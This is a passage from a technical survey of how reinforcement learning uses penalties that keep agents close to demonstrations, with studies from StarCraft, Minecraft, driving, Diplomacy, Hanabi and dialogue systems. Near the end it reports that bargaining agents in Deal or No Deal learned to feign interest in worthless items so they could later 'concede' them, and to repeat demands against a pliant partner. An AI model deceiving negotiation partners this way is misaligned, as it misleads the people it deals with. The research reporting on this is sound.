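The constraint was the only listed method to beat the demonstrator. The two plain penalties used the same distance measure as the constraint, so the comparison is fairly direct. But the fixed penalty scored below learning without demonstrations, which suggests that its weight may have suited the task badly, and both penalties' scores varied a great deal between runs. The constraint's advantage was much smaller on simpler tasks.

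A limit on distance is also useful when designers want some imitation to last. Tan, Tian and Denoyer (2022), in *Regularized Soft Actor-Critic for Behavior Transfer Learning*, wanted video-game characters to complete a mission in a particular style. Their method sets a target for the cross-entropy between the agent's policy and a policy trained to imitate the demonstration. This cross-entropy is the reverse-KL divergence plus the entropy, or randomness, of the agent's policy. The algorithm raises the weight on imitation when the cross-entropy is above the target and lowers it toward zero when the cross-entropy is below.

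Tan and colleagues ran one test, in which a car had to hit another car in the top-left corner of the map. The demonstration showed it circling backwards in the lower half, so copying it exactly made the mission impossible. They first tried adding a constant reward for imitation, which they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Only a value of 0.1 produced a car that hit the other car and kept some of the demonstrated style. At 0.2, the mission reward fell from 0.92 to −0.24. Their own method met all three targets they set and still completed the mission, although stricter targets lowered the reward and took longer to reach.

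The grid of fixed rewards used one random seed and left a wide gap between 0.1 and 0.2, so the test shows that the usable range was narrow but not that it was hard to find. The test also varied a reward for imitation, not the weight of a penalty. Designers still have to choose a target, but it is easier to interpret than λ because it directly sets how similar the behaviour should be.

### Replacing the expert

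The remaining methods keep the penalty but improve the reference policy. A simple version, which Gong and colleagues tested as a baseline, gradually moves the reference policy toward the agent's current policy. It scored 6,955 on HalfCheetah, 2,656 on Hopper and −7.4 on the arm, slightly above the fixed penalty at λ = 0.1, but only 32% on the aircraft.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations*, train the reference policy alongside the agent. Their method, HYPO, calls this policy the guider. At first the guider clones the demonstrations. A classifier estimates the probability d that a step came from the expert, and the guider's training weights each demonstrated step by

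α − η / (d(1 − d)),

where α is a constant and η is the share of the agent's own steps that already look like the expert's. The designers assume that this share is known and raise it during training. The guider also clones the agent's steps, with weight 1/(1 − d), so those that most resemble the expert's count most. At d = 0.5, increasing η from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the weight of a demonstrated step by 1.6. The guider thus shifts from the expert toward the agent, and the penalty between agent and guider stops holding the agent to the expert's level.

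HYPO needs only the states and actions from demonstrations, which can be incomplete. Yang and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots, a football game and a drone simulator, all with rare rewards and demonstrations from partly trained agents. It outperformed POfD and other methods on the robots by a wide margin, and its performance changed little with the number and quality of demonstrations. However, HYPO also reduces the penalty weight during training, and these comparisons don't separate the effect of the improving guider from that of the shrinking weight.

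Gong and colleagues improve the demonstrations instead. Each round of their method, IRPO, clones the demonstrations, trains the clone with a reverse-KL penalty, and records new demonstrations with the trained agent, replacing older ones that score worse on some measure of quality. The next round starts with a fresh clone of the improved data. This worked better than continuing with the trained agent, and they attribute this to the lasting effect of poor early experience on a network.

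After two rounds, IRPO scored 7,678 on HalfCheetah, 3,045 on Hopper, −5.3 on the arm and 54% on the aircraft. In the main comparison, it beat the fixed, decaying and moving-reference penalties on every task. Compared with the best fixed weight from the earlier table, it was clearly ahead only on Hopper and the aircraft, and it did worse on the arm, where the fixed penalty scored −2.9. A second round also requires a second full run of practice.

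The aircraft task shows how the best penalty weight changes as the demonstrations improve.

| Penalty weight λ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone only | 17% | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 45% | 49% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 54% | 68% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 36% | 51% | 62% | 61% |
| 0.001 | 38% | 48% | 57% | 66% |
| No penalty | 26% | 48% | 44% | 56% |

The best penalty weight λ was 0.001 with the original demonstrations and 0.1 from the second round on. Better demonstrations therefore justify a stronger penalty, and a schedule that only shrinks λ doesn't allow for improvement in the reference policy. Much of the gain came from the data alone, since success without any penalty rose from 26% to 56%, but the right penalty added another 16 percentage points in the last round.

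Replacing demonstrations requires a way to rank them, and the choice of ranking affects how the agent behaves. Preferring shorter trajectories gave the 54% success rate on the aircraft in round two, compared with 43% for no preference and 42% for preferring smoother ones. But it also raised the average jerkiness score from 11 after the first round to 41, though with large variation between flights, while preferring smoother trajectories kept it at 13. The original demonstrations reflected the controller's smooth flying, and once the agent's own flights replaced them, only the ranking could preserve that smoothness.

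## What has the penalty achieved in robots, driving and games?

Designers penalise departures from demonstrations for two reasons. Often they only want the agent to earn reward sooner, and an agent that could learn everything by itself would lose nothing by ignoring the expert. The second reason applies to agents that share a road or a game with people, who expect others to behave roughly as people do. A car that consistently keeps left will crash in a country that drives on the right. Such an agent has to stay close to human behaviour to do its task well, however long it trains.

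A finished system's score rarely shows how much the penalty contributed, because the system usually starts from a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations and may also plan ahead while it acts. The most useful experiments therefore remove the penalty or vary its weight, and change as little else as possible.

### Keeping skills that have not yet paid off

In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player makes thousands of decisions, each with about 10²⁶ possible choices. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play it. The researchers first trained a clone to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Before reinforcement learning, the clone ranked above 84% of human players. Agents that started from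 this clone then learned by playing against one another, with a KL penalty throughout for diverging from it. The game reward came only at the end and was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Vinyals and colleagues used the penalty to help exploration and to preserve a variety of strategies. Suppose an agent already plays well with ground units. If it builds aircraft before it knows how to use them, it loses more games, so the reward discourages building them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the long sequence of correct steps that would make aircraft worthwhile. The clone's training data include games by people who used aircraft well, so the penalty keeps the agent's probability of trying them from falling to near zero.

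DeepMind measured what the human data contributed by adding one use of the data at a time to a reduced version of the training, which had one map and one pairing of the game's three races.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Clone, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
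| The same, plus rewards for following recorded human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent rated below the game's "very easy" computer opponent, which rated 418. Reinforcement learning that started from the clone but had no penalty gained 84 points over the clone, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 62% of games against it. Adding the penalty gained another 380 points, which means a 90% win rate against the agent without it. The rewards in the last row also keep the agent near human play, since they depend on how closely it reproduces what a person built in a particular recorded game. DeepMind added these rewards on top of the penalty, so the table doesn't show whether they could have replaced it.

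The benefit also depends on how good the clone is. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later StarCraft II project, argued that constantly penalising departures from the clone suited AlphaStar because AlphaStar's clone was already strong. TStarBot-X had a weaker clone, so it also penalised departures from the agent's own earlier versions, which improve during training.

OpenAI found a similar effect in Minecraft, where players must gather materials and craft tools in a fixed order to make better ones. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) began with about 70,000 hours of online videos, which show the screen but not the player's key presses and mouse movements. A separate network, trained on a much smaller set of recordings with known actions, inferred the missing actions. OpenAI trained an agent to imitate the labelled videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten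 minutes, with a reward for each item along the way. The task usually takes a proficient player more than twenty minutes.

Starting from random behaviour, the agent earned almost no reward and never reliably collected logs, usually the first step. Starting from the general clone, it reached a reward of about 13 and learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but not to smelt the iron. OpenAI then trained the clone further on videos of the opening minutes of play. Starting from this early-game clone, the agent reached a reward of 25. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. For people given the same goal, the figures were 57%, 15% and 12%.

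All of these clone-based runs used a KL penalty toward the starting policy. When OpenAI removed the penalty and started from the same early-game clone, progress stalled after 100,000 of about 1.3 million episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. A likely explanation is that, while practising these earlier steps, it forgot later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, before they could earn a reward.

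The agent probably failed to smelt iron because the general clone gave smelting too low a probability, even when the agent had everything it needed. The penalty preserves the clone's probabilities, including those that are too low. Better-chosen demonstrations solved the problem, so the rise in reward from 13 to 25 came from the change in data.

### Robots that start from large clones

Many robots now use vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are usually first trained to imitate a large collection of demonstrations, so they also risk forgetting what they learned during later reinforcement learning.

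*ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on a real robot arm with an objective that, like TD3+BC's, combines Q-values with an imitation loss. Training began on recorded data and continued with live practice, during which a person could correct the arm. After 45 to 90 minutes of practice, the average success rate on eight tasks was about 96%, far above that of supervised training. The improvement reflects what reward, practice and human corrections added to imitation, so it doesn't show how much the imitation loss helped the reinforcement learning.

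*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), another project with vision-language-action models, left the penalty out. This saved the memory a second network would need and gave the robot more freedom to explore. In one simulated task, the demonstrations showed a robot grasping a can and carrying it to its target, but the trained policy learned to push it there instead. A strong penalty would have discouraged this shortcut, which would be a loss if the designers cared only about where the can ended up, but not necessarily if they also cared about how it got there.

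### Driving among recorded people

Rewards and demonstrations have complementary weaknesses in driving. Recordings of ordinary driving are plentiful, but few include near-collisions, so a policy trained only to imitate them has little to learn from in the most dangerous situations. A reward can penalise collisions directly, but it is much harder to write one that covers every other aspect of good driving.

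In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a driving policy at Waymo with a demonstration-likelihood penalty and a simple reward. The reward is zero as long as the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. The car loses 0.6 points at 0.4 metres from another vehicle, and up to 2 points if it leaves the road. Nothing in the reward encourages the car to reach a destination or drive smoothly, so the policy has to learn those habits from the demonstrations, which came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco.

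Lu and colleagues sorted the recorded scenes by how likely a collision or near-miss was. On the riskiest scenes, their method had 38% fewer failures (hitting something or leaving the road) than imitation alone and 40% fewer than reward alone. The second comparison nearly isolates the effect of the penalty, because the reward-only method was the same kind of actor-critic algorithm without the imitation term. Removing that term made the car less safe, even though the reward measured only safety. The reward-only car also swerved more and accelerated abruptly.

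The combined method also depended less on having the right demonstrations. Cloning did much worse when trained on only the hardest 1% of scenes, while the combined method remained robust.

In all these tests, the other road users repeated their recorded movements. They could not brake or swerve in response to the car, so the results don't show how well real drivers would cope with it.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, looked more directly at compatibility. They used self-play, in which copies of the same policy control every car in a scene. Copies can settle on habits that work among themselves but that no person would expect, such as driving very close together. To discourage this, Cornelisse and Vinitsky cloned 30 minutes of human driving and trained the policy to minimise

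(1 − λ) · (ordinary reinforcement learning loss) + λ · KL(clone ‖ π).

The clone is the first argument of the divergence, as the expert is in a likelihood penalty, but the algorithm computes the divergence in states that the learning cars reach. The ordinary loss comes from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. A car receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise, and a crash removes it from the scene.

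They tested the policies on 10,000 new traffic scenes, first with copies of a policy controlling all the cars and then with the policy controlling one car among recorded human drivers.

| Policy | Other cars | Reaches goal | Collides | Leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Copies | 49% | 14% | 15% |
| Clone | Recorded people | 44% | 14% | 19% |
| Self-play, no penalty | Copies | 86% | 9% | 6% |
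| Self-play, no penalty | Recorded people | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| Self-play with penalty | Copies | 87% | 6% | 7% |
| Self-play with penalty | Recorded people | 76% | 15% | 9% |

The penalty made a modest difference when the car drove among copies of itself. When it drove among recorded human drivers, adding the penalty alone cut collisions almost by half. The penalised car still collided about as often as the behavioural clone, but it reached its goal far more often. It also left the road slightly more often than the unpenalised car, which may reflect flaws in the human data. Replaying the recorded drivers' estimated actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, because the steering has to be inferred from recorded positions.

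On the training scenes, a penalty weight of 0.06 reduced the average distance to the human driver's path from 1.32 to 0.54, while the share of goals reached fell by only about one percentage point.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky also argue that self-play prepares a car for human traffic better than training among the recorded drivers does, but the evidence is mixed. With the penalty, cars trained by self-play reached their goals among recorded drivers more often than cars trained among those drivers did (76% against 73%), but they also collided more often (15% against 11%).

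More recent work has replaced the small clone with a much larger model of traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a pretrained model that predicts the movements of all road users to supply both a KL penalty and a reward for actions to which the model assigns high probability. The trained drivers were competitive with imitation-trained policies on a Waymo benchmark for realistic traffic, and their networks were up to 50 times smaller than large generative models. Designers can therefore use a large model of human driving during training without running it in every simulated car afterwards.

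### Search that stays near human moves

A network trained to imitate a strong chess player tends to be weaker than the player. People look ahead before they move, and a network that only predicts their next move has trouble reproducing the results. The strongest version of Maia, a chess program trained purely to imitate people, plays hundreds of Elo points below the players it copies. Programs that search many moves ahead can play far better than people, but often in ways people find hard to follow.

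In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) searched ahead with a penalty for moving away from a clone of human play. In chess and Go, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly simulates continuations of the game and concentrates on promising moves. Earlier work had shown that the standard version of this search approximately maximises expected reward with a KL penalty toward whatever policy suggests the moves. The exploration constant controls the strength of the penalty.

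The table gives the share of human moves that each setting predicted correctly.

| Exploration constant | Chess, players rated about 1100 | Chess, players rated about 1900 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone, no search | 51.1% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 (strong pull toward the clone) | 51.2% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
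| 0.5 (weak pull) | 47.4% | 52.4% | 57.1% |

Some search improved the predictions, presumably because it models the thinking ahead that a clone misses. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the clone while predicting people better than it did. Strength and human likeness begin to conflict only when the penalty becomes too weak, and this happens sooner for weaker players. At a constant of 2, search gives the best prediction of strong chess players but predicts beginners worse than the clone does. The right weight therefore depends on how far ahead the human players look.

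Jacob and colleagues then extended the idea to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at the same time, and players have to cooperate with rivals to make progress. The researchers used the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

Tree search doesn't work when moves are simultaneous, because the best move depends on what the others are choosing at that moment. The new algorithm, piKL, instead considers up to 30 moves per player, which it draws from the clone. It then goes through many rounds in which each player adjusts its probabilities in response to the others. In each round, the probability of a move is proportional to

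exp( [Q(a) + λ · log π₀(a)] / (κ + λ) ).

Q(a) is the move's average value against the other players' choices so far, π₀ is the clone, and κ shrinks toward zero over the rounds. Once κ is negligible, the expression becomes π₀(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the one-step solution from the courier's junction. Each player's probabilities now depend on everyone else's, so the rounds are meant to reach an equilibrium, where no player can do better after counting the penalty.

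Scores in Diplomacy range from 0 to 1. Suppose one move's expected score is 0.01 higher than another's. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy's odds of choosing the better move over the other are about 1.1 times the clone's. With a weight of 0.001, they are about 22,000 times the clone's, so even a small advantage can override a strong human preference.

Jacob and colleagues tested how well each version predicted human moves in 226 held-out games, and played 700 games with each version against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people about as accurately as the clone but scored 1.4 times as much. With a milder penalty, λ = 0.001, it predicted people less accurately than with λ = 0.1, but it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. One plausible reason for the higher score is that the agent needs to anticipate the other players, and the penalty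 makes its predictions of them more realistic.

However, most of the gain in strength came from search. In a mixed pool of programs, the clone averaged 7.9% of the points, search without a penalty averaged 31.3%, and piKL (λ = 0.001) averaged 32.9%. The last two figures each have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the penalty's contribution is small and uncertain. Even the unpenalised search considered only moves the clone had suggested, which already kept it fairly close to human play.

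### Why a human starting point isn't enough

An agent can also improve at Diplomacy by practising against itself, but AlphaStar's results suggest that starting from a clone of human play would not keep it playing like a human. This problem is worse in a game that involves cooperation.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because many conventions can work equally well, but only if all the players follow the same one. When an agent practises with copies of itself, they drift away from human conventions together. The reward doesn't push them back, because an unusual signal works as well as a familiar one when every partner understands it.

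Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, measured this drift. They trained several agents with the same network design and tested each in games against a varied population of programs. An average player would score 14.3%.

| Training | Score against the population |
|---|---|
| Self-play from a random start | 13% |
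| Self-play from a human clone | 15% |
| The same, but proposed moves during training still come from the clone | 20% |
| Practice against near-exact clones, with no penalty on the agent | 18% |
| Self-play with a penalty toward the clone | 28–29% |

Each score has a standard error of one percentage point. Starting from the clone added about two points, and the penalised method added another 13 or 14. As training continued, the unpenalised agents became steadily worse at predicting human moves, including the one that began as a clone. The penalised agent, Diplodocus, improved its score while keeping most of its accuracy. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the penalty, because Diplodocus also used a different algorithm for finding equilibria and varied the size of the penalty.

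That variation is the main change from piKL, which uses a single λ and so models all players as equally willing to depart from common habits. Because some people play more conventionally than others, Bakhtin and colleagues' version, DiL-piKL, draws each player's λ at random in every round of the search. A player with a large λ plays much like the clone, while one with a small λ looks harder for the best move.

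Diplodocus also predicts other players' moves using weights from 0.0001 to 0.1, but chooses its own using a weight of 0.0001. This lets it anticipate fairly ordinary human play while choosing strong moves itself. On the first turn it uses a larger weight, 0.01, so that its openings are more varied and resemble people's.

In the table, the agent that practised against clones is an extreme case of this separation, with no penalty on itself and a nearly infinite one on the other players. It learns to exploit mistakes that the clones make but people would avoid. Its lower score suggests that modelling the other players realistically matters more than giving the agent complete freedom.

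Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in 200 anonymous games, each with one program playing against six humans. Each program played 50 games, and the 62 human players ranged from beginners to experts.

| Player | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (stronger penalty in training) | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Best-ranked human | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low (includes a weaker penalty in training) | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
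| Practice against clones | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| Self-play from a random start | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games. The margins, which are standard errors, are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people or the agent trained against clones, but the results do show that it was better than the agent that learned with no human data. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which program was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

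*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes Cicero, in which Meta used piKL again to play the full game of Diplomacy, where players negotiate in writing between moves. A clone predicted the players' moves from the board and their messages. The search then looked for better moves, with a penalty for departing from those predictions, and a language model wrote messages that fitted the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. This shows that the approach can work in negotiation with people, but it doesn't separate the penalty's contribution from that of the dialogue system or the search.

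### Cooperating with strangers at cards

The card game Hanabi is purely cooperative, unlike Diplomacy, where a program can do well by outplaying some of the people in the game. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. The team scores up to 25 points, but three wrong plays reduce the score to zero. A hint often implies more than it literally means, so partners with different conventions easily misunderstand each other.

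The usual way to train an AI partner for people is to train a clone to imitate human play, then use reinforcement learning to find the policy that does best alongside the clone. This policy can learn to rely on the clone's quirks. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that such an agent averaged 23.2 points with the clone, compared with 19.7 for two copies of the clone playing together. With a varied group of people, the agent averaged 16.7.

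Hu and colleagues used a penalty in each of three stages:

1. They generated new games by searching ahead with penalties of various sizes toward a clone of 235,000 human games. A network trained on these new games imitates a range of players, from average to very strong. With the weakest of the penalties, two copies of it averaged 22.7 points.
2. They trained a partner for this network with Q-learning, but had it choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + 0.1 · log π₀(a|s), where π₀ is the original human clone. When two actions have nearly the same value, the agent prefers the one a person would be more likely to choose.
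3. During play, the agent searches ahead again, this time with a strong penalty toward the policy from the second stage. It departs from that policy mainly when the search finds a serious mistake, which is most likely in situations that never came up in training.

The penalty's weight differs between stages because it serves a different purpose in each. Large weights help the agent imitate people, while the small weight in the second stage mostly decides between actions of nearly equal value.

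In the first experiment, 56 people each played one game with a human expert, one with the usual kind of agent and one with the new agent, without knowing which was which. They averaged 14.5 points with the human experts, 16.7 with the usual agent and 17.2 with the new one. The standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the two agents were practically indistinguishable. Participants who were experts averaged 23.1 points with a human expert and 19.3 with the new agent. Experienced players share well-established conventions, and the training data came from a site where few of them play.

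In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with the new agent and 21.2 with the usual one, and got a perfect score in 32% of games rather than 23%. Neither difference was statistically significant at the conventional threshold (p = 0.097 for scores and 0.058 for perfect games). Hu and colleagues could not collect enough games to test the three stages separately, because their budget was limited and experiments with people are hard to organise. The new agent also searched during play while the usual one didn't, so part of its lead may come from the search.

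## How has the penalty been used to train dialogue systems?

Like a partner in Hanabi, a program that talks with people has to behave in ways they understand. In a conversation, the state is everything both sides have said so far, and the action is what the system says next. The reward usually comes only at the end, when it is clear whether the user got what they wanted, even though success may have depended on a question asked ten turns earlier.

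Training can take thousands of conversations, so researchers commonly replace people with a simulated user, a program that picks a goal, such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant, and answers the system accordingly. A strategy that works on the simulator may still fail with people. If the system also writes its own sentences, it may learn to produce odd or meaningless ones because they earn the most reward.

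Recorded conversations show what people do, but Su, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management* that a system trained to copy them ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. They also note the usual problems of gaps in the recorded data and imperfect experts.

### Choosing what to say next

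A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user do something specific, such as book a table. In many of these systems, the policy chooses only the type of reply, for example asking for a price range, and a separate component puts it into words. Training can therefore make the system's strategy drift, but not its wording.

Su and colleagues trained a system that gives information by telephone about roughly 100 restaurants in Cambridge and chooses among 14 types of reply. It earns 1 point for a successful conversation and loses 0.05 for every turn, so a ten-turn conversation scores 0.5 if it succeeds and −0.5 if it fails. The expert was an earlier system that already worked well, and the demonstrations were 720 of its conversations with real users. Two thirds of these were for training.

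Su and colleagues added a true demonstration-likelihood penalty to an actor-critic algorithm. At every update, the algorithm draws 64 examples from the demonstrations and minimises

−(expected return) + 10 · (negative log-probability of the demonstrated replies) + 0.01 · (squared size of the network's weights).

The weight of 10 is heavy, since they scaled returns to lie between −1 and 1, and it doesn't shrink during training.

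With simulated users, the penalty sped up learning from scratch. Without the penalty, a system that started as a clone got worse at first and took about 400 conversations to improve on the clone. The best results came from starting with a clone and keeping the penalty. Su and colleagues published the success rates only as learning curves, so the exact size of the gain is hard to state. Their second algorithm, eNACER, finds each update by solving a least-squares problem, so there is no loss to add the penalty to. Applying the supervised loss separately after each update didn't help.

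Wang, Peng and Wong (2020), in *Learning Efficient Dialogue Policy from Demonstrations through Shaping*, used demonstrations without a penalty. Their agent multiplies its own probability for each action by a score from a clone, then rescales the results. To compute the scores, it draws several actions from the clone and counts how often each appears. With ten draws and their settings, an action drawn every time would score 0.997 and one never drawn 0.073, so the clone can favour one action over another by a factor of up to about 14 but can't rule any out. The resulting policy resembles the solution for a reverse-KL penalty, but the scores only influence which actions the agent takes. The Q-values it learns include no penalty for departing from the demonstrations.

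Wang and colleagues also give their agent a shaping reward based on how closely a state and action resemble a demonstrated pair. They intended this reward to leave the best policy unchanged, but two details mean this isn't guaranteed. The algorithm picks the action with the highest learned Q-value without adding the potential back, and it sets γ to 1 in the shaping formula while discounting ordinary rewards at 0.9.

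The comparison with other agents is still useful because one of them, a version of DQfD, does use a supervised loss to penalise departures from the demonstrations. All the Q-learning agents had the same demonstrations in their replay buffers, so plain Q-learning differed from DQfD mainly in lacking that loss. The tasks included booking cinema tickets, with and without a payment step. The table gives the share of conversations that succeeded.

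| Agent | Tickets, simulator | Tickets, people | With payment, simulator | With payment, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 33% | 42% | 37% | 40% |
| Q-learning | 82% | 56% | 66% | 26% |
| DQfD | 81% | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | 82% | 74% | 70% | 62% |

The supervised loss slightly lowered the success rate with the simulator but raised it by 16 and 24 percentage points with people. The loss may have kept the agent's strategy closer to what people expect, which the simulator didn't reward. Or plain Q-learning may still have been catching up when people talked to the agents, since they did so after a fixed amount of training. Each success rate with people is based on only 50 conversations, so the difference between 72% and 74% is a single conversation.

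Wang and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 25 to 125. With just 25, their agent's average success rate during training was 5 percentage points higher than DQfD's on booking cinema tickets and 10 points higher on booking taxis. The shaping methods therefore seem to make better use of a small set of demonstrations than the supervised loss does. On restaurant reservations, the hardest of the original tasks, no agent succeeded more than 57% of the time in simulation.

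Demonstrations can also serve only to guide exploration. Cordier, Urvoy and colleagues (2020), in *Diluted Near-Optimal Expert Demonstrations for Guiding Dialogue Stochastic Policy Optimisation*, argue that supervised losses tie an agent too closely to the quality of its expert. Their expert, a set of handwritten rules, conducted half of the training conversations in one version and chose half of the individual replies in another. The agent learned from the resulting rewards as if it had made every choice itself, with no added term to make it resemble the expert.

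In the tests, the agents helped simulated users find restaurants in Cambridge and San Francisco and choose laptops. After 1,000 conversations, Q-learning without the expert succeeded 58% to 73% of the time, depending on the task. When the expert conducted half of the conversations, it succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. An actor-critic algorithm already succeeded at least 96% of the time without the expert, so the expert could add little.

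Most of the advantage for Q-learning disappeared with longer training. Across checkpoints from 6,000 to 10,000 conversations, the agent without the expert averaged 94% to 97% success, and the agent with it averaged 87% to 98%. Both could also outperform the rules. When the simulator misreported 30% of what users meant, the rules succeeded in 76% of laptop conversations, the agent without the expert in 82%, and the agent with it in 85%. These results support using an expert to reduce the training needed, but they don't show whether the agents would suit real users. The objective also doesn't keep the agents' behaviour close to the expert's.

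### Imitating without a reward

Some conversations have no clear goal to reward. A customer may not know which film they want, and a good salesperson will chat, share an experience and then suggest something. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Replicating Complex Dialogue Policy of Humans via Offline Imitation Learning* that no available simulator could imitate such a customer, so they trained their dialogue policy only on recorded conversations.

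One method's main objective is to match the expert's occupancy measure, which it estimates from recorded transitions between one turn and the next. It adds λ times the ordinary cloning loss to this objective. The cloning loss is a regulariser, but the method uses no reward, so both terms pull the policy toward the expert. Adding the cloning loss makes it possible to train on raw text. On MultiWoZ, a collection of about 8,000 English conversations, it reduced the average negative log-probability of the recorded actions from 69 to 14, and further changes brought this down to 4.8. Performance was stable for λ between 0.01 and 1 and got worse above that.

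The full method predicted exactly what the person did next in 23% of turns on MultiWoZ, compared with 19% for cloning. On Inspired, a set of about 1,000 film recommendations that involve more social skill, the figures were 20% and 17%. On two Chinese datasets with simpler choices, the gains were modest.

Sun and colleagues also report that, between the first and second halves of MultiWoZ conversations, the clone's accuracy fell by 4 percentage points and their method's fell by 1. They take this as evidence that their method reduces compounding errors. But the earlier turns in these tests always came from the recorded speakers, so a wrong prediction never affected what followed. The test shows better prediction late in a conversation, but not whether the policy would recover from its own mistakes. They also report no task success rates, since nobody talked with the system.

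| Study | How it uses demonstrations | Penalises departures while pursuing reward? | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Supervised loss added to the reward objective | Yes | Simulated users |
| Wang and colleagues | Influence on the choice of actions, plus a shaping reward | No, but their DQfD comparison does | Simulated users and people |
| Cordier and colleagues | Expert takes over part of the practice | No | Simulated users |
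| Sun and colleagues | Occupancy matching plus a supervised loss | No, because there is no reward | Recorded conversations |

### Negotiating in human language

When a neural network writes the replies itself, every word is an action, so reinforcement learning can change the language as well as the strategy. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) studied both in a bargaining game. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls, and each player knows only their own values for the items. The whole set is worth 10 points to each player, and both score zero if they fail to agree.

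Lewis and colleagues first trained a model to imitate people in 5,808 negotiations. The model wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so they trained it further to raise its score by negotiating with a fixed copy of itself. They kept the copy fixed because, when both sides learned, their language diverged from human English. Diplomacy agents that practised only with one another drifted from human conventions in the same way.

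As a second safeguard, the algorithm made one supervised update on human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates. Alternating updates in this way approximates a demonstration-likelihood penalty. The reward updates used a step size of 0.1 and the supervised one 0.5. If the network changes little within a cycle, the combined change is about

0.4 · (gradient of the reward) + 0.5 · (gradient of the demonstrations' log-likelihood),

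which corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, ignoring the limits that the algorithm also placed on large gradients.

Some drift remained. Lewis and colleagues measured it with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each word a person wrote. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. On new human negotiations, perplexity rose from 5.47 for the clone to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues note that this may partly reflect a change in the content of the system's messages rather than worse language.

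The strategy changed more than the language did. The table compares scores against the clone with scores against people, who thought they were playing other people. During play, two of the systems also simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages.

| System | Score against clone | Deals with clone | Score against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
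| Clone | 5.4 | 88% | 4.7 | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning with supervised updates | 7.1 | 90% | 4.3 | 67% |
| Clone with lookahead | 7.3 | 93% | 5.2 | 72% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94% | 4.6 | 57% |

Reinforcement learning raised the system's average score by 1.7 points against the clone but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The trained system often repeated the same demand in different words, which worked on the clone because it gave in easily. People tended to walk away, even though this earned them nothing. In the negotiations with people that ended in a deal, the trained system averaged 6.4 points and the clone 6.2. Lewis and colleagues say that their trained system outperformed the clone with people, which is true only of these negotiations.

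The trained negotiators also learned to show interest in an item worthless to them so that they could later "concede" it. The sentences were ordinary English, and the supervised updates did little to discourage using them deceptively. Keeping a system's wording close to human wording therefore doesn't ensure that its strategy stays close to human strategy. Cicero's penalty, by contrast, applied to the game moves.

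### Charging for every word

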